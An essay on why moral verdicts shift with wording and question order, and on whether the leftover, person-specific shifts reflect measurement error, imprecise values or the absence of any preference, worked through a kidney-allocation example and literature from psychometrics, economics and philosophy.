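# When Moral Verdicts Change with Wording: Measurement Error, Imprecise Values or No Underlying Preference

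## What remains after wording and order are accounted for

Moral judgments depend partly on how a question is asked. A person may call an act permissible under one description and wrong under another, or give a scarce kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Thursday, although the facts of the case are the same. These shifts matter to philosophers, who often treat judgments about cases as evidence for moral theories, and to engineers who train AI systems on people's moral choices and need to know what a recorded choice measures. Some of the shifts follow patterns shared by whole groups of people, which a statistician can estimate and subtract. For some people and some cases, opposite verdicts remain after this adjustment. There are at least three competing explanations: the person has one fixed preference but reports it with error, has values too imprecise to settle the case, or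 has no preference until asked.

### Frames, framing effects and order effects

A frame is a feature of how a case is presented, such as its wording or its place in a series of questions, that researchers assume makes no difference to what is morally at stake. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. A questionnaire can describe pulling the lever as saving the five or as killing the one. Both descriptions are true, and readers of either know that if the lever is pulled, five people live and one dies. The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) define the idea formally in *(A, f)*. A person chooses from a set of alternatives A under a frame f, which is observable information that affects the choice even though it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives.

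A framing effect is a difference in verdicts caused by a difference in frame. The best-known moral example is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students read that a disease would probably kill 600 people and chose between a safe programme and a gamble. When the safe programme was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. Another group read that under the same programme "400 people will die", and 22 percent chose it.

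An order effect is a framing effect in which the frame is a case's position among other cases. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked philosophers and other academics to rate the lever case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating was 3.2 when the case came first and 4.2 when it followed a case in which the agent saves five people by pushing or dropping someone into the path of a runaway boxcar. Since 4 is neutral, the average verdict on the same act went from mildly good to mildly bad. Order affected philosophers who claimed expertise on the problem about as much as everyone else, and the same was true of participants told to reflect before answering.

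A researcher who wants to learn people's moral values from their judgments has good reason to start by treating wording and order as nuisances, meaning influences to measure and remove. The same patient lives or dies however the case is described. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that someone who judges it wrong to divert the trolley is committed to judging it wrong when the narrator has a Scottish accent, and that wording is no more relevant than accent. A practical reason is that the researcher usually wants to predict verdicts on new cases that somebody else will word. The standard model for this work gives each person a utility function over the features of a case, and the person prefers one patient to another exactly when that patient's utility is higher. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) set out this model in *On the Pros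 and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* before questioning its assumptions. Wording is not among the features, so in this model it can only be interference.

The assumption that wording and order are irrelevant can fail. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the psychologist David Mandel's proposal that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If they do, the two wordings of the disease problem describe different prospects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt the proposal, partly because the pattern should then have been just as strong when a scenario came second. Order can also carry information, if one case draws attention to a causal feature of the next that the reader would otherwise have missed. A change of presentation that gives someone a new reason isn't a frame in the sense used here, and subtracting its effect would remove part of the person's moral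 view.

### A model with four terms

Let L be how strongly person i leans toward judging case c "permissible" (positive values) or "wrong" (negative values) in frame f on occasion t.

L(i, c, f, t) = s(i, c) + g(f) + r(i, c, f) + e(i, c, f, t)

The person-and-case term s is this person's leaning on this case, averaged over frames. The general frame effect g is the shift that people share. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments on positive and negative wording in moral judgment and found an average effect of half a standard deviation, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias. The term r is the extra shift that this frame causes in this person on this case. The last term, e, is occasion noise, which covers whatever differs when the same question is asked twice in the same frame, such as mood, attention or a slip of the hand.

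The general effect can differ from case to case. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data, coming second raised the badness rating of the lever case by a full point and lowered that of the pushing case by 0.3. A careful analyst therefore estimates the general effect separately for each case, and also removes any tendency a person has to lean one way under a given wording regardless of the case. The term s is only an average, and calling it the person's real view already assumes one of the competing explanations.

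Two hypothetical respondents, Ana and Ben, judge the lever case under the "saving" and the "killing" wording. We ignore noise for now.

| | Ana, "saving" | Ana, "killing" | Ben, "saving" | Ben, "killing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-and-case term | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| General frame effect | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Person-by-case-by-frame term | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Leaning as measured | +1.4 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
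| Leaning without the general effect | +0.9 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Ana and Ben both reverse their verdicts in the raw data. Without the general effect, Ben would judge the act permissible under either wording, so that effect explains his reversal. Ana would still give opposite verdicts. Her remaining reversal is residual frame dependence, or the remainder, meaning changes of verdict between frames that are specific to a person and a case and that persist after an analyst has accounted for general frame effects and chance variation between occasions.

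The second half of that definition is harder to satisfy than the first. Suppose Ana answered once under each wording. Her corrected leanings of +0.9 and −0.5 fit a frame term of plus and minus 0.7 with no noise. They fit equally well a frame term of zero and two unlucky days. Each combination of person, case and frame has yielded one number, and that number is the sum r + e. With n independent askings per frame, the expected squared gap between her two averages is

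(r₁ − r₂)² + 2σ²/n

where r₁ and r₂ are her frame terms and σ² is the variance of the noise. Her squared gap is 1.96. If n is 1, a noise variance of 0.98 would account for all of it, and nothing in her data tells us what the variance is. If she answers five times under each wording, the scatter among answers to the same wording gives an estimate of σ². Noise of 0.98 would then contribute only about 0.39, and a gap that stayed at 1.96 would have to come mostly from the frame.

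Most framing experiments cannot show how many people would change their verdicts, because each participant sees only one frame. Demaree-Cotton considers a case in which 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of another call an act right, and infers that about 70 people in 100 would have switched. That inference assumes that nobody moves against the trend. If some do, up to 90 in 100 could have switched. Even if verdicts split evenly under both wordings, everyone could be switching, half in each direction, and the experiment would show no framing effect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore argue that comparisons between groups cannot show how many people framing affects, and they tested the same people under different frames.

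Researchers need to ask people repeatedly, but it matters what they repeat. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed more than 400 people the same six choices between kidney patients twice in every session, over three to five sessions. Each time, they reshuffled the order of the patients' features and which patient appeared on the left, so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. This was sensible because remembered answers aren't independent. But layout is also a frame, and their stability score pools all the layouts, so it mixes r with e. Verdicts also change when the frame stays the same. In *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary published by Imperfect Cognitions, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe people who revised their verdicts on the same dilemmas about a week later.

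### Disagreement and changes of mind

Disagreement between people belongs to s, the term that differs from person to person. A group can split evenly even if each member always gives the same answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one comparison the group divided 53 to 47 between the two patients, although the average participant chose the same patient about 86 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that individuals waver on this case, when most of the division was between individuals.

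A lasting change of mind also belongs to s, which in that case changes over time. For example, two participants interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A person who has changed her mind should give the new verdict in every frame from then on. With residual frame dependence, the old verdict comes back whenever the researcher returns to the old wording. A researcher who uses one wording in the first week and another in the second cannot tell the two apart. Changes of mind for reasons may also be less common than one would hope. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that they could not easily explain the changes in moral judgment he observed.

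### The kidney case

In the example used for the rest of the argument, a hospital has one kidney and two patients. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant and has waited 2 years for it. Patient B would gain 6 years and has waited 6. A respondent puts weight w on years gained and 1 − w on years waited, and favours the patient with the higher weighted total.

Score of A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

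Score of B: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

A gets the kidney only if w exceeds 0.5. Suppose one wording of the case elicits a weight of 0.58 from this respondent and another elicits 0.42. A scores 6.64 under the first wording and gets the kidney, but scores only 5.36 under the second, so B gets it. If these weights are already corrected for the general effect and held steady when the researcher repeated each wording, the whole difference between them counts as remainder.

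The reversal occurs only if the weight changes and the two patients' scores are close. If A stood to gain 20 years, A's score would be 2 + 18w, which exceeds 6 at both weights, so the respondent would look consistent. This fits Boerstler and colleagues' finding that participants switched patients more often when the two patients' estimated scores were close.

### Three readings of the remainder

Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who ranks equity above efficiency one day and says the opposite the next, although nothing relevant has changed. They write that we would not know which policy the doctor "really prefers, if either". The phrase "if either" leaves open that the doctor may have no underlying preference, and much depends on how seriously one takes that possibility.

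On the error reading, the respondent in the kidney case has a real preference, a hidden fixed weight that her answers report inaccurately because each wording distorts them in a way specific to her and to this case. If her weight is 0.53, she favours A and her answer for B was a mistake, whereas if it is 0.47, her answer for A was the mistake. Her two reports average exactly 0.5, so we cannot tell from them which answer was mistaken. Asking her with more wordings might settle it, provided that their distortions tend to cancel out. On this reading, the remainder is measurement error that better measurement can remedy.

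On the imprecision reading, her values fix only a range of acceptable weights, say from 0.4 to 0.6, and nothing in them selects a point within it. A wins at some of these weights and B at others, so her preference is incomplete, meaning that she neither ranks one patient above the other nor ranks them equal. Each wording leads her to a weight inside the range, and neither answer misreports her values. She still has definite views in other cases, for instance when A would gain 20 years and wins at every weight she accepts. Imprecision differs from indifference, which Boerstler and colleagues raise as another explanation of unstable choices. A few extra months of life for A ought to decide the matter for an indifferent person, whose weight is exactly 0.5, but need not decide it for her. The imprecision reading is about one person's values, so it leaves open whether the case shows moral indeterminacy,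 where there is no fact about which verdict is correct.

According to the no-preference reading, the respondent had neither a weight nor a range of weights before she was asked, and she constructed her preference while answering, partly from the wording. Daniel Kahneman states this view most clearly in a passage from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that Stephen Butterfill quotes in his lecture notes *Framing Effects and Mikhail’s Linguistic Analogy*. In some cases, Kahneman writes, "there is no underlying preference that is masked or distorted by the frame", and "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". He had two cases in mind, the disease problem and a question Thomas Schelling put to his students. According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive*, Schelling asked them whether the tax exemption for a child should be larger for the rich than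 for the poor. If Kahneman is right about the kidney case too, there is no fact about which patient the respondent favours apart from any description, and testing more wordings will not reveal one.

Butterfill objects that this conclusion does not follow from framing effects alone, and in his companion notes, *Framing Effects*, he judges that the evidence does not settle Kahneman's claim about ethical judgments. One reason for caution, suggested in a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, is that people may hold intuitions that are each entirely stable but contradict one another. Our respondent might be firmly convinced both that a kidney should go where it does the most good and that those who have waited longest should come first. Her verdict would then depend on which conviction the wording brought to mind, even though she had held both before anyone asked.

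## Reading the remainder as error around a hidden true value

On the error interpretation, a person's answers to the kidney case are like repeated readings from a kitchen scale weighing the same parcel. The parcel has one weight, but the readings differ a little, and we have to infer the weight from them. Whether that is possible depends on why the readings differ.

### From a fixed value to a changing verdict

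Suppose a new respondent, Clara, faces the choice described earlier, in which patient A gets the kidney if the weight on years gained exceeds 0.5. If Clara has a fixed weight of 0.53, A scores 6.24 and B scores 6, so she favours A whether or not anyone asks her.

The weight that her answer expresses in frame f on occasion t is

w(f, t) = w* + r(f) + e(f, t)

Here w* is the hidden true value, 0.53, and r and e are the frame term and the occasion noise of the earlier model, now expressed as shifts in Clara's weight. The noise averages zero. Suppose one wording emphasizes years of life and raises her weight by 0.08, while another emphasizes waiting and lowers it by 0.08. Leaving noise aside, she answers as if her weight were 0.61 under the first wording and 0.45 under the second. A's score drops from 6.88 to 5.60, so her verdict changes from A to B. The error reading adds to the earlier model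 the claims that a single number lies behind her answers and that her verdict for B misrepresents it.

Without noise, averaging the two weights gives the true value, 0.53. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 and Clara answers once under each wording, the average has a standard error of about 0.07. It then falls below 0.5 about one time in three, and the researcher wrongly concludes that she favours B. With 50 answers under each wording, the standard error is 0.01 and the chance of the wrong conclusion drops to about 1 in 700.

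Repetition removes only the random part of the error. If the researcher asks Clara 100 times, always using the wording that emphasizes waiting, the average settles near 0.45, and the small standard error makes the wrong conclusion seem well supported. More data of the same kind will not reduce this systematic bias.

Using several wordings helps if their distortions cancel. In Clara's case they cancel only because the example makes them equal and opposite. Suppose the researcher writes one question that dwells on years of life and three that dwell on waiting, with the same shifts as before. The average is now 0.49 and B wins. With three questions that dwell on years of life and one that dwells on waiting, the average is 0.57. Or suppose the questionnaire always prints waiting times in bold, which lowers her weight by a further 0.05 under every wording. Two balanced wordings then average 0.48,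 and the researcher can't detect the problem from her answers.

### What a "true score" is

Psychologists have a well-developed theory of this kind, classical test theory, which splits an observed score into a true score and an error. The idea came from astronomy. Repeated sightings of a planet disagree, and if many small independent disturbances cause the disagreement, the average approaches the planet's true position. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating marks for student essays the same way, with the average mark from competent critics as the true one.

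The modern theory defines the true score T of a person as the expected value of the observed score X, and the error as whatever is left:

T = E[X], error = X − T

In classical test theory, errors average zero by definition, because the error is the observed score minus its mean, and subtracting a quantity's mean from it always leaves a mean of zero. An astronomer's measurement errors may not average zero, for instance if the telescope is misaligned.

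The expected value is also an average over repeated measurements, but people remember, learn and get tired, which can change their answers. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook gave the theory its standard form, got around this with a thought experiment borrowed from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Someone asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, asks again, and repeats this many times. His true score is the proportion of favourable answers. In Lazarsfeld's account, Mr. Brown's answers vary because he isn't certain how he feels. The textbook therefore assigns a true score to a man who may have no settled opinion.

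Critics within psychometrics centre their objection on the fact that an expected answer exists whether or not it measures anything. The sum of a person's shoe size and the number of letters in her surname has an expected value and comes out almost the same every time, though it measures nothing. A respondent who secretly tosses a coin to choose between each pair of kidney patients also has a true score of one half.

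Even where a hidden value exists, the true score can differ from it. If a verdict for A scores 1 and a verdict for B scores 0, Clara's hidden preference for A is a 1. With the noise assumed above, she picks A about 86 percent of the time under one wording and 31 percent under the other, so her true score, averaged over the two wordings, is about 0.59. Someone who had no view about the patients, but whose answers happened to split 59 to 41 in favor of A, would have the same true score.

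For this reason the error reading needs the hidden value to be a common cause of a person's answers to many different questions, not just an average. Psychometricians treat hidden quantities this way in latent variable models. This claim is falsifiable. If Clara's weight is 0.53 and the two wordings shift it by 0.08 either way, she should reverse her verdict only in cases whose tipping point lies between 0.45 and 0.61. If A stood to gain 11 years, the tipping point would be 0.44 and she should choose A under both wordings. At 8 years it would be 0.67 and she should choose B under both. If she reversed at 15 years, where the tipping point is 0.31, we would have to give up either the fixed weight or the assumed size of the distortions. But a correct prediction would not show that she has a fixed weight, because a person whose values allow any weight from 0.45 to 0.61 could produce the same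 pattern.

### Recovering preferences when each person answers once

Usually a researcher sees each person in only one frame, and so cannot average that person's choices across frames. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out how much can still be learned about a population from such data. They consider a choice between two options under two frames. In their running example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for targeted advertising. Suppose 40 percent of customers consent when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out.

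The method rests on four assumptions. Frame separability means that a person's preferences do not depend on the frame, and the default counts as a frame because it meets this condition. Frame exogeneity means that the frame a person gets is unrelated to how she would choose, which random assignment guarantees. The consistency principle is that anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option. Frame monotonicity means that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody consents only when consent is not the default.

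From these the arithmetic follows quickly. A customer who consents under opt-in has gone against the default, and by monotonicity she would also have consented under opt-out. That gives 40 percent who consent in either frame. The 35 percent who refuse under opt-out would likewise have refused under opt-in. So 75 percent of customers are consistent, and because exogeneity makes the two groups of customers comparable, the share of consistent customers who prefer to consent is

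0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 0.53

The other 25 percent follow the default. The share of the population that prefers consent is between 40 percent, if all the default-followers really prefer to refuse, and 65 percent, if they all really prefer to consent. These bounds are the two observed rates.

These estimates depend heavily on the assumption of monotonicity. Without it, some people who appear consistent may in fact choose against whichever default they get. The share of consistent customers who prefer consent could then be anywhere from 53 to 100 percent, and the bounds for the whole population widen to 5 and 100 percent. Goldin and Reck point out that without monotonicity, a majority may choose one option under both frames even though a majority prefers the other.

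This is awkward for moral judgments because, once an analyst has subtracted the shared effect, there is little reason to expect the remaining shifts to push everyone the same way. A wording that emphasizes waiting might lead Clara to give less weight to years gained, but annoy another respondent into giving them more.

### The pension data

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before then, new employees had to sign up; afterwards, the firm enrolled them unless they declined. Enrolment was 49.1 percent under the first rule and 85.9 percent under the second. The four assumptions imply that 63.2 percent of employees were consistent and that 77.7 percent of these preferred to enrol.

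The assumptions are fairly plausible here. The frame depended on an employee's hiring date, and employees hired before and after the change had similar characteristics. Frame separability would fail if employees read the default as advice from the firm. But in that case, employees who were not enrolled automatically would have moved their contributions towards the new default rate, and they did not.

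Data on how long employees stayed at the firm also give the result some outside support. Employees kept the employer's matching contributions only if they stayed for two years, so those who expected to leave earlier had less reason to join. In groups where the method found a stronger preference for enrolment, more employees were still at the firm two years later (R² above 0.9). The consistent choices therefore seem to have reflected something real about their plans.

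The results for employees whose choice followed the default depend on what one assumes about them. The table gives Goldin and Reck's estimates, all of which rely on the original four assumptions.

| Further assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them preferring enrolment | Share of all employees preferring enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 49.1 to 85.9% |
| They prefer enrolment as often as consistent employees do | 77.7% | 77.7% |
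| They prefer it as often as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| People override a default only when enough is at stake for them | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The data count against the second row. Groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who preferred to enrol, so the consistent employees' preferences are a poor guide to those of the others. The last two rows' estimates for the inconsistent employees differ by 15 points, and we cannot tell from the enrolment figures which is right.

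Assigning half the firm's new employees to each rule would not have solved the problem, because 67.5 percent would have enrolled, about 10 points below the share among consistent employees. On average, each person who follows the default would have counted as half enrolled and half not, pulling the enrolment rate towards 50 percent. Goldin and Reck make the same point about a referendum with two wordings. If the referendum needs a supermajority, randomising the wording evenly can change the outcome, and they suggest that the consistent voters' choices may then be the best guide.

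### What the method takes for granted

Goldin and Reck's framework assumes that every person strictly prefers one of the two options, which rules out the possibility that the 25 percent of customers who follow the default in the privacy example have no preference about their data. The observed rates of 40 and 65 percent cannot test this assumption, because they would be the same whether all of the inconsistent customers secretly wanted to consent, all secretly wanted to refuse, or none had ever formed a view. If none had formed a view, it would be misleading to say that between 40 and 65 percent of the population prefers consent. The correct description would be that 40 percent prefer to consent, 35 percent prefer to refuse, and 25 percent prefer neither.

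Goldin and Reck acknowledge that the data leave the preferences of inconsistent people "entirely unrestricted". They add that anyone who assumes inconsistent people lack preferences worth counting should end the analysis with the consistent group. Their method assumes that hidden preferences exist and estimates them, so its success with consistent employees is no evidence that the other employees' choices reflect errors around a true preference.

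One of their extensions comes closer to showing what these people prefer. It uses what they call a decision quality instrument, which makes people less susceptible to the frame without changing their preferences. More time to decide is an example. Suppose that, with more time, 45 percent of customers consent under opt-in and 50 percent refuse under opt-out. Then 95 percent are consistent, 20 points more than before. The share who consent under both frames has risen by 5 points, from 40 to 45. So a quarter (5 out of 20) of the customers whom the extra time made consistent prefer to consent.

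This result is informative about people whose choices used to follow the frame. Defenders of the error reading will say that the extra time revealed a preference that haste had obscured, but the percentages would be identical if people formed the preference during that time. Goldin and Reck assume that the instrument leaves preferences unchanged, and they note that this assumption generally cannot be tested with data of this kind.

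One weakness of the consistency principle is that it removes only the errors that the frames cause. An employee who declines to enrol under either default may do so only because she overvalues having money now, and the method would record her mistake as her preference. In the kidney case, a respondent biased against older patients might favour the younger one under every wording and so look consistent.

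### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, take a more cautious approach that doesn't rely on a hidden preference. They propose that economists judge a person's welfare from her choices alone. One option ranks above another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, they leave the pair unranked. They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that any criterion that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

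One of Bernheim and Rangel's illustrations is close to the kidney case. A consumer weighs two goods, and the weight on one of them moves between a low and a high value depending on an irrelevant number that she has just seen. One bundle of goods counts as better than another only if it wins at both ends of the range. Applied to Clara, and again ignoring noise, this means that A ranks above B only if A wins at both 0.45 and 0.61. A does so when A would gain 20 years, but when A would gain 10 years the patients stay unranked. On the error reading, there is a right answer for Clara in that second case, even if nobody can find it. Bernheim and Rangel make no such claim, so their test is compatible with error, with imprecise values and with the absence of any preference.

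Applying this cautious criterion requires seeing the same person choose in several frames, or having a model that predicts what she would do, and Goldin and Reck object that such data are rare. The word "never" in the criterion also makes no allowance for accidents. If Clara picks A 99 times in the 20-year case and once clicks on B by mistake, the criterion no longer ranks A above B. Bernheim and Rangel do let an analyst exclude some choices on stated grounds, for example because the situation confused or manipulated the person. But the analyst has then begun to sort answers into genuine ones and errors, which the criterion was meant to avoid.

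### The case for the error reading

The main attraction of the error reading is its simplicity. It needs only one number for each person and a distortion for each frame, whereas the imprecision reading needs a range and an explanation of how wording determines a point within it. The error reading also makes predictions that could prove false, such as the limits on where Clara should reverse, and it implies that researchers can address instability by writing more and better-balanced questions. It is also consistent with Clara's instability in close cases, since a scale that is off by a few grams can misrank two parcels only when they weigh nearly the same.

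The most direct support for this reading comes from how people react to their own inconsistencies. If an answer was a slip, the person should want to correct it once she notices it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with choices between lotteries. They first asked participants whether they wanted their choices to obey certain rules of consistent choice, such as transitivity, under which someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R must prefer P to R. About 85 percent did, while only about 10 percent accepted deliberately absurd rules mixed in with them. Participants then chose between lotteries, often broke rules they had endorsed, and had the chance to reconsider. In 47 percent of these violations they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13 percent they gave up the rule. They left just over a third of the conflicts unresolved.

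Later work makes the result look less general. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they were. They dropped the absurd rules, displayed the lotteries to show participants why they might want to break a rule (to avoid regret, for example), and let them revise all their choices. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70 percent were intentional and 30 percent were mistakes. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option should not change the choice.

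Consistency, the rule nearest to framing, is not one of those two. In Herweg and colleagues' version, if two lotteries offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, a person who prefers one of them to a third lottery must also prefer the other to it. Here too they found more intentional violations than mistakes. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out, which would preserve the error reading. Herweg and colleagues also describe a result more favourable to that reading. In an experiment by Benjamin and others, people first chose separately under two presentations of the same lotteries and later saw both together. On average, they revised their choices towards agreement.

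All of this evidence concerns money, and people may feel differently about a verdict on who gets a kidney. Even when people do revise their answers, that doesn't establish that they held a hidden value all along. Someone can want her two answers to agree without already having a view about which to keep, and she might pick one on the spot. The error reading also requires evidence that people who correct themselves reach the same verdict whichever wording they saw first.

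## Reading the remainder as imprecision in a person's values

Clara's verdict for patient B counted as a mistake because her values fixed a weight of 0.53 on years gained. Dora, another respondent, thinks that years gained and years waited matter about equally, but nothing she believes makes 0.53 a better figure than 0.47. She too gives the kidney to A under one wording and to B under another. If her values are no more precise than "about equally", both verdicts are compatible with them, and she has no mistake to correct when she sees the two answers side by side.

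### Preference as agreement within a set

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann proposed describing a person with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions in place of a single one. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, set out his rule, which for the kidney case becomes

A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U

Here U contains every utility function that the person's values allow. If every function in U scores A above B, she prefers A. If some score A higher and others score B higher, she has no preference between them. She isn't indifferent either, since indifference would require every function to give the two patients the same score. When U has only one member, the rule reduces to the ordinary model, in which preferences are complete, meaning that every pair of options is either ranked or tied.

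Suppose Dora's values allow every weight w from 0.4 to 0.6, with one utility function for each weight. B scores 6 under all of them. A's score, 2 + 8w, rises from 5.2 when w is 0.4 to 6.8 when w is 0.6. Some functions therefore rank A higher and others rank B higher, so Dora prefers neither patient.

Aumann's rule describes what Dora prefers, but it does not determine what she will answer when a questionnaire makes her choose. The imprecision reading adds the hypothesis that the question's wording sets the weight her values leave open, for instance at 0.58 under one wording and 0.42 under another.

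Frames can still cause errors on this reading. If A would gain only 8.5 years, A scores at most 5.9 within Dora's range, so she prefers B. A very one-sided wording might push her to 0.65, where A scores about 6.2, and she would then choose A against her own values. A defender of the imprecision reading can therefore accept that part of the remainder is error.

Imprecise values also differ from imprecise beliefs. In Nielsen and Rigotti's example, a person who cannot choose between two insurance policies may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill or how much risk she is willing to bear. Economists describe the first problem with a set of probabilities and the second with a set of utilities. A better prognosis would help a doctor who didn't know whether A would gain 8 years or 12, but it wouldn't help Dora, because she already knows how many years each patient would gain.

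### The sweetening test

Emil, unlike Dora, has a weight of exactly 0.5 and is indifferent between the two patients. If a researcher asks which patient should get the kidney, both Emil and Dora may reply that they have no preference. The researcher can tell Emil from Dora by "sweetening" one option, which means improving it slightly. If A gains d extra years, A's score becomes 2 + (8 + d)w, and A wins if w exceeds 4/(8 + d).

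| Years A would gain | A wins if w exceeds | Emil (exactly 0.5) | Dora (0.4 to 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | Prefers B | Prefers B |
| 10 | 0.50 | Indifferent | No ranking |
| 10.5 | 0.47 | Prefers A | No ranking |
| 12.5 | 0.38 | Prefers A | Prefers A |

An extra half year raises A's score from 6 to 6.25 for Emil and breaks the tie. A single extra day would also have broken it. For Dora, the sweetened A wins at weights above 0.47 but still loses at weights between 0.4 and 0.47, so the choice stays open. A wins at every weight she accepts only if it gains more than two extra years.

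Dora cares about the half-year, since she prefers the sweetened A to the original A at every weight, but she ranks neither against B. If she were indifferent between the original A and B, these answers would be inconsistent, because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other.

The test works only if people can say that they have no preference. As *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (2005) points out, someone with complete preferences could make any choice that an undecided person makes when forced to choose. Framing can also make Emil look as unmoved by the half-year as Dora. If a wording that dwells on waiting lowers his reported weight to 0.42, the sweetened A scores about 5.6 and he chooses B.

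Dora's pattern also exposes her to an objection. Suppose a surgeon offers to operate on A immediately, which would give A 10.5 more years. Dora reads a form that emphasizes waiting and chooses B. A week later, a second form that emphasizes years of life leads her to switch to A, who would now gain only 10. Her values permitted each decision, but together the decisions lose A half a year and benefit no one. The philosopher Martin Peterson describes a version with money, in which a person pays again and again to get back to where she was. He uses it to argue that people should choose at random in such cases. Dora could also avoid the loss by remembering her first decision and sticking to it.

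### What the missing ranking could be

In decision theory, Leonard Savage hinted at the sweetening argument in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007). Philosophers usually discuss it through Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. A slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one either, as it would if the original two were equally good, so they are not equally good. Philosophers disagree about how the two careers are related, and their answers suggest different accounts of Dora.

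Raz himself holds that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. On this view, Dora's values would provide no overall comparison between A and B, although she can compare them on years gained or years waited.

Ruth Chang thinks that such options are comparable after all, through a fourth relation that she calls parity. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to count as exactly equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small improvement in a single respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, must be comparable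 with Mozart. A parallel argument would start with a patient A who gains 8 years and clearly loses to B, then add one day at a time to A's gain.

This argument has the same form as the paradox of the heap, in which one more grain never turns a few grains into a heap. In Dora's case, though, one more day does make a difference. When A's gain passes 8 years and 8 months, A's score at a weight of 0.6 rises above 6, and her utility functions no longer all rank B above A. Chang can reply that A and B can still be comparable when the functions rank them differently.

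James Griffin and Derek Parfit prefer to call such options roughly equal. Parfit imagines a novelist and a poet competing for a literary prize, neither worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first but not necessarily better than the novelist, because comparisons between poets and novelists are inherently rough. Rough equality can be just an imprecise form of being equally good, whereas parity is a new relation.

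John Broome explains these cases by vagueness. He would have us hold patient B fixed and line up versions of patient A by years gained. B is better at one end of the line and A at the other. For Dora, the zone between them runs from 8 years and 8 months to 12 years. If the patients in this zone are incomparable with B, it is false that A is better and false that B is better. Broome holds that it is neither true nor false that A is better, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. (Whether moral words or moral facts are vague is a further question.)

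Broome's argument depends on his collapsing principle. Under this principle, A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A but not false that A is better than B. A zone in which both claims are plainly false therefore could not shade gradually into the zone where A is better, because any borderline version of A would count as better. Since the edges of such zones do look gradual, Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague. Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the principle. Others defend the vagueness account as more economical. Everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, they argue, so there is little reason to add incomparability or a fourth relation.

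A more deflationary view is that Dora has a precise weight, perhaps 0.53, but doesn't know what it is. Donald Regan, who holds that there is always a ranking, would have to explain her hesitation in some such way. This view again assumes a hidden true value, but now she has trouble knowing her preference as well as reporting it. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, object that if two options were merely too close to call, a bonus for one of them should let her see which is better. But this objection works only if her ignorance is slight. If all Dora knows is that her weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, she will still be unsure when A gains half a year more.

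The same range of weights can represent all of these accounts. For a defender of ignorance, one weight is correct and Dora does not know which. For Broome, each weight is an acceptable way to make "better" precise. For Raz or Chang, the range describes her values completely, and there is nothing further to discover or make precise. Sweetening shows that Dora is not indifferent, but it does not show which of these accounts is right.

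### How people respond to sweetening

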